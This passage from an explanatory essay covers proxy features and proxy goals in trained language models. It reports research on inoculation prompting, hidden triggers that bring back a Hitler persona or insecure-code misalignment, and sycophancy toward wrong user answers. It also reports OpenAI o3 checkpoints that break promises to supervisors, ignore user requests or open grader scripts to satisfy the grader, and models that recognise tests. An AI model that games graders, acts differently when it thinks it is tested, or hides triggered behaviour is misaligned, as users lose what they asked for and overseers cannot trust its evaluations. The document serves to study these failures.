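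$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes for reward. Suppose the original model uses lists in half its answers and the score difference is 0.64. With $\beta = 1$ the share of lists rises to 65.5%, matching the raters' preference. With $\beta = 5$ it rises to 96%.

Bharadwaj's team tested whether reward models relied too much on style by using a language model to rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed. They compared the choices of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The models' choices differed from the majority view in only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, so many readers may like lists. They differed in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, although the raters who produced the training data had preferred jargon only slightly. Jargon is therefore the clearer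 proxy feature, though some of the difference may arise because the test used different raters.

The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted style. Disagreement fell by 17 points for jargon but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the correction went too far. Answer length poses a similar problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two ways of reducing reward models' preference for length also made them less accurate overall. The models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

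Agreement with the user can also be an incidental cue. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer and, for each, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The increase grew with the number of replies. This pattern could come from raters who like agreement or from a reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones, and the measurement doesn't show which.

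An automated reward can introduce a cue in the same way, as OpenAI found when ChatGPT began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to a reward used in training a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The habit still spread to other modes. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and also showed the habit.

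### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for developers who know about an unwanted habit but can't easily remove it from the data. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the habit, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

In their simplest test of inoculation, which adds an instruction describing an unwanted habit to training examples, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the model learned both habits. With "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model answered in French.

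Their explanation resembles gradient starvation. The instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training pushes the model less towards speaking Spanish in general. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still has to learn them.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a planted proxy feature. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a 3 or 4 and all others had a 2 or lower. The test data reversed this link. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false link. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

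The method therefore requires developers to know the unwanted trait in advance, and it is sensitive to wording. In a test on maths problems where the user's answer was always right, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's later tendency to agree with wrong answers. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. In the settings where Wichers and colleagues could measure this relationship, instructions that brought out more of the trait before training generally suppressed it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

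### When the remedy becomes a new cue

Inoculation puts the same instruction beside every example of the unwanted trait, so the instruction becomes a cue for the trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When they asked the trained model its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. In most runs, inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this answer when the instruction was absent from the prompt. With the instruction present, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. A differently worded inoculation left fewer triggers.

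Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers. When the inoculation instruction was present, it gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

Mixing good data with bad can also hide a fault in a model. Training on insecure code can make a model misbehave on tasks far removed from coding. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful answers. On general questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. The format acted as a cue for the misbehavior, so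 testing without it did not reveal the fault.

Training a model to give consistent answers is not a general remedy for proxy features. Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. The methods had almost no overall effect on false links like the one between ambiance and ratings, and they tended to make models agree more with users' mistakes.

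Developers who use inoculation prompting need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training instruction, including ones with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to choose these prompts. Prompts that produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than comparing the text alone.

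## From proxy features to proxy goals

An unwanted line of code or a misplaced refusal affects one answer, but developers also train language models to act over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a grader scores the model's attempts at tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A system trained this way can acquire a proxy goal, which it pursues competently because that goal coincided with the intended one during training.

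A proxy feature becomes a proxy goal only if the system acts over many steps, stays competent when conditions change, and steers towards the proxy. Suppose developers reward a survey drone for every second that a heron is in view, and the herons in all its training flights stand in streams. A drone that follows streams earns nearly as much reward as one that looks for herons. Over farmland where herons hunt in fields, it may fly expertly along the stream and film no birds. If it flies around a bridge that blocks its way and returns to the water, it is steering towards the stream. If it instead crashes into the first hedge, it has lost its competence in an unfamiliar place.

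A coyote classifier that relies on a boulder may name the wrong animal, but it does nothing to bring more boulders into view.

### CoinRun

The founding experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which an agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention the CoinRun agents and the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals as two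 famous cases of right outputs for wrong reasons.

Langosco's team also trained agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels, which made the failure much less common. Suppose the coin moves in 2% of levels and an agent that runs right misses it in half of those. The agent loses only 1% of the available reward, but those levels are the only ones where going to the coin earns more than running right. Like photographs of bobcats at the coyote site, they separate the target from the proxy.

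This remedy was easy because the researchers knew about the coin's position, could move the coin at will, and had a reward that still depended on the coin after they moved it.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" called for the same behaviour on every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralisation formally with causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an environment's variables, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. It treats an agent as a map from each possible version of the environment to a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An agent is "robustly capable" if its policy is the best in every version, so its failures can't come from a lack of skill.

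In this framework, training can't separate two goals $U$ and $U'$ if the same policies are best for both in every training environment:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U \mid \pi] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\sigma[U' \mid \pi] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $\sigma$ is one version of the environment and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of versions used in training. The two goals can still require different actions in a version outside $\mathcal{S}$. This is the same underspecification problem that arises with cues, applied to goals.

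Friedl and colleagues apply the framework to honesty. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, which nobody measured. An honest agent, which reports its own best estimate, would get the same marks in training as an agent that reports whatever the evaluators would accept as true. If the wind gauge later jams at zero and the evaluators trust it, the honest agent may answer "windy" while the other answers "no wind".

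The researchers prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. Training might still produce honest agents nearly every time, and developers who can examine a model's internal workings can also use that evidence.

Language models can also fail at new tasks they are still able to do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to respond to multiple-choice questions as either of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused questions labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first the model used each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with RL on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers.

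The model adopted the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The overall pattern was the same in a variant where the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, which requires knowing the correct answer. The researchers deliberately built these policies into the model, so the experiment shows what selection by reward can do, but not how often such policies arise naturally.

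Their mathematics also covers policies that earn the same, highest reward. If two of these begin with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the model's behaviour, the logarithm of the ratio between their shares grows at the rate

$$(w_1 - w_2)(r^* - \bar r),$$

where $r^*$ is their reward and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. The more common one therefore pulls ahead, even though the reward never favours it. A small initial leaning towards one of two indistinguishable goals could grow in the same way.

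### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a proxy goal in large language models. They studied reward-seeking, the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on information it has absorbed about what its grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing boat that spun in circles for reward. The boat was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a reward. By contrast, a model behaves as intended but is still reward-seeking if it decides not to fake its test results because a grader would probably notice.

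Such a model is indistinguishable from an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader, much as an auditor changes the background behind an animal. They did this by training the models further on invented memos, news articles, style guides and other documents, about 4,600 for each claim about the grader. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

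One copy of a model learned from documents that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models responded, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The opposing preferences were necessary. In early trials the researchers changed the preference of only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a style favoured by fictional EU laws, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law. When two parties want opposite things, the model has to side with one of them. The researchers measured the result as

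$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers the alternative, and $p_2$ is how often it uses the same style when the two parties swap preferences. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

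They then applied it to checkpoints, copies saved at different stages, from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
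|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke promises at about the same rate before and after reading the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. It changed much more after reading the opposite documents, which said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred task completion. Both sets also discussed honesty, and that alone may have made the models more honest. This would explain why the early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set, but not why the late one responded so differently to the two.

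The style tests support the same conclusion. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints sided increasingly with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law as training went on. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If the documents had become more influential in general, those results should have changed too.

Training gpt-oss-120b on reward hacking raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 percentage points to 86. The model was therefore already somewhat sensitive to the grader before this training.

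The results apply to coding tasks and to models without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that an overlooked difference between the documents could favour one party. In some environments the models seldom recalled the implanted information, so a small shift there could be due to poor recall.

### Why more variety may not help

A boulder that predicts coyotes at one camera site is absent from others, so training on many sites makes each site's scenery less useful for prediction. Every RL task, however, has a grader that assigns the reward. The grader's presence is uninformative because every task has one, but what it rewards differs between tasks and always determines the score. A model can therefore succeed by working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, however varied the tasks are. Training methods that favour links that hold across all training settings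 would also keep the link between satisfying the grader and scoring well.

Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, notes that there isn't always a single grader, since tests score some tasks and reward models score others. But he says enough tasks have an identifiable grader that models reason about "the grader" and search for it.

Selection can be described with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads in a population. If attempts pass on their traits unchanged, the change in a trait's average level $\bar s$ is

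$$\Delta \bar s = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\bar w},$$

where $w$ is how strongly training reinforces an attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts have a trait, and 60% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises to 60% after one round and 69% after two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the prediction on a very simple policy with a fixed list of actions. Traits that went with high reward became more common, and traits that went with low reward became rarer.

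Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework held up in the researchers' tests on various RL pipelines and models.

An invented example shows why more varied training might favour reward-seeking. Suppose a model can succeed at a task with either a local habit, which works only for that kind of task, or a general strategy of pleasing the grader. Each local habit starts out 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. Training consists of 1,000 tasks, and on each one the model succeeds once with each of the two strategies, which raises that strategy's odds by 1%. If all the tasks are of one kind, both strategies gain equally and the local habit keeps its lead. If the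 tasks are split evenly among ten kinds, each local habit gains from only 100 successes while the general strategy gains from all 1,000 and ends up nearly eight times as likely as any local habit.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, but presents it as a hypothesis. Even if reward-seeking starts out less likely, enough extra variety in training can make it dominant, and the boundary where this happens is close to a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also treats the outcome as depending on both how likely each pattern was at the start and what training selects.

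Variety favours both pleasing the grader and doing what the user wants over local habits, because both are general strategies. Pleasing the grader gains its advantage on the tasks where the grader makes a mistake. Suppose the grader and the user agree on 99% of tasks. Pleasing the grader succeeds every time, and pleasing the user succeeds 99% of the time. If each success again raises a strategy's odds by 1%, ten extra successes in 1,000 tasks shift the odds by only about 10%. After 100,000 tasks, the grader-pleasing strategy has 1,000 extra successes, and the odds have shifted by a factor of about 21,000. Real training isn't this simple, since reinforcement weakens as a behaviour becomes common, but small grader errors can matter a great deal over a long run.

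More accurate graders reduce the pressure toward reward-seeking. If the grader is always right, pursuing the intended goal and pursuing reward score equally well, and the model's initial tendencies may determine which one training strengthens. Making the grader perfect partway through training also creates no pressure to remove reward-seeking that has already formed.

Testing on held-out tasks doesn't expose the problem, because the same kind of grader scores them. The closest wildlife equivalent is a classifier that has learned to predict the volunteers' labels instead of which animal is in the picture. If the volunteers regularly label small deer as hares, this classifier will score better than an accurate one at every held-out site they labelled. Only labels from someone who knows the animals better would reveal the error.

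Strategies other than pleasing the grader could also be rewarded in every training environment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model might pursue reinforcement for each individual action, or might aim to be deployed regardless of reward. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that these aims are plausible because, like reward-seeking, they are simple and fit well across training, but it warns that much of its analysis is speculation.

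The o3 results are consistent with the argument but do not test its claim about variety. The late checkpoint had more RL than the early one, and more RL could increase reward-seeking even on a narrow set of tasks. A direct test would give copies of one model the same amount of RL, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then compare how far each copy sided with the grader.

### What carries over from wildlife

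The wildlife audit still gives developers a place to start, but each of its steps meets a new difficulty.

| Wildlife practice | Version for an RL-trained model | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| List the collection variables | Record what scored each task and what the model could see of it | The model may infer a grader that isn't on the list |
| Collect the missing combinations | Add tasks on which the usual grader would be wrong, and have careful people score them | The model may learn to please the careful people |
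| Swap the background | Change what the model believes about the grader | The model may recognise the test |
| Hold out whole sites | Hold out whole kinds of task and judge them by a separate standard | The separate standard needs better information than the grader had |

Collecting the missing combinations helped in CoinRun because the reward stayed tied to the coin. Developers can reward a language model for honest answers that the old grader would have marked down, but the new reward also depends on a grader's judgement. The model could become honest or learn that these tasks have a stricter grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that widening the training distribution may therefore fail to prevent reward-seeking.

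Probing a model's internal features is also less informative here. A bird classifier doesn't need to represent the camera site, but a capable coding assistant must represent tests, graders and users to do its job. Finding the grader in its features therefore shows only that the model encodes this information. Changing those features is a better test of whether the model uses it. According to Højmark and colleagues, when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that information.

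A model can represent both the intended target and the proxy. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint received a request for an odd number, along with data showing that a grader rewarded even ones. It explicitly disregarded the request so that it could satisfy the grader. The researchers picked out this example, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the model understood the request. Removing such a fault may require changing which of the two the model acts on, rather than teaching it something new. Retraining the last layer can make a similar change in a classifier that already detects the animal.

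Unlike camera-trap classifiers, some models can also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that taking a bad action now might make it more likely to do so again later. In their examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting goals its developers shared. A model with a proxy goal could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training would not change the goal.

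### Models that recognise a test

A coyote classifier can't detect that it is being tested at a new site, so its errors there are informative. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that testing before release could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so measuring how recognition affects behaviour requires comparing tasks that differ only in how much they look like tests.

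Højmark and colleagues saw the effect in some transcripts. When a prompt set the grader's preference against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Another model's transcript included the reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Both answers would count as evidence against reward-seeking, although the second was based on a reward-seeking reason. Putting information about these preferences in training documents avoids an obvious conflict in the prompt, but the coding task itself may still look like a test.

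If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it has learned to use signs of testing as a cue, and passing more tests of the same kind is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Barzdukas and colleagues built a simplified case with six kinds of task. Whichever three kinds they used in RL, their model learned to perform on those and refuse on the other three. In another version, the tasks had dates. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model on that year's tasks but not on those from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. Regular retraining on recent data can help at a camera site, but it would not improve this model on tasks dated after its latest training data.

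### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic can explain the agent's behaviour in CoinRun without saying it had a goal. The agent had learned to move right and jump when an obstacle appeared, and no training level had rewarded anything else. Describing the end of the level as its goal adds no new prediction. The researchers could also prevent the failure by moving the coin in a few training levels, just as changing the training data can prevent other shortcuts.

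The evidence from language models can be interpreted in a similar way. A model trained on thousands of documents about a grader's taste in code may treat that taste as more relevant to coding than a law or a memo from executives. The effect also didn't appear when *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL.

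Intended behaviour can also generalise from training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used RL on realistic situations to encourage beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training tasks, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If a good general disposition can develop this way, there is no reason to assume that models will learn a general disposition to please the grader instead.

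The sceptic is partly right about CoinRun, because nobody tested how flexibly the agent pursued the end of the level. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, but they still say the field lacks a principled account of how such agents generalise.

The relevance explanation is weaker for o3. Both checkpoints read the same documents, but the late one followed the grader more often, and there was no comparable rise in the pairs without a grader. The shift also appeared with quotation marks, loops, error handling and broken promises, so a single coding habit would not explain it. In up to a third of samples on the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints searched for the grader or opened its script to learn what would score well. Seeking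 information in order to bring about an outcome resembles pursuing a goal more than reacting to a cue does.

Because of the Olmo result, we can't yet say that RL generally produces reward-seeking. Olmo may have had a different amount or kind of RL, or may have absorbed the documents less well, and no one has separated these explanations. The OpenAI benchmarks can't show that RL doesn't produce reward-seeking, because a model that had learned to please graders could also do well on them. Applying the contrastive test to the models from the OpenAI study would show whether their good behaviour changes when they believe the grader wants something else.
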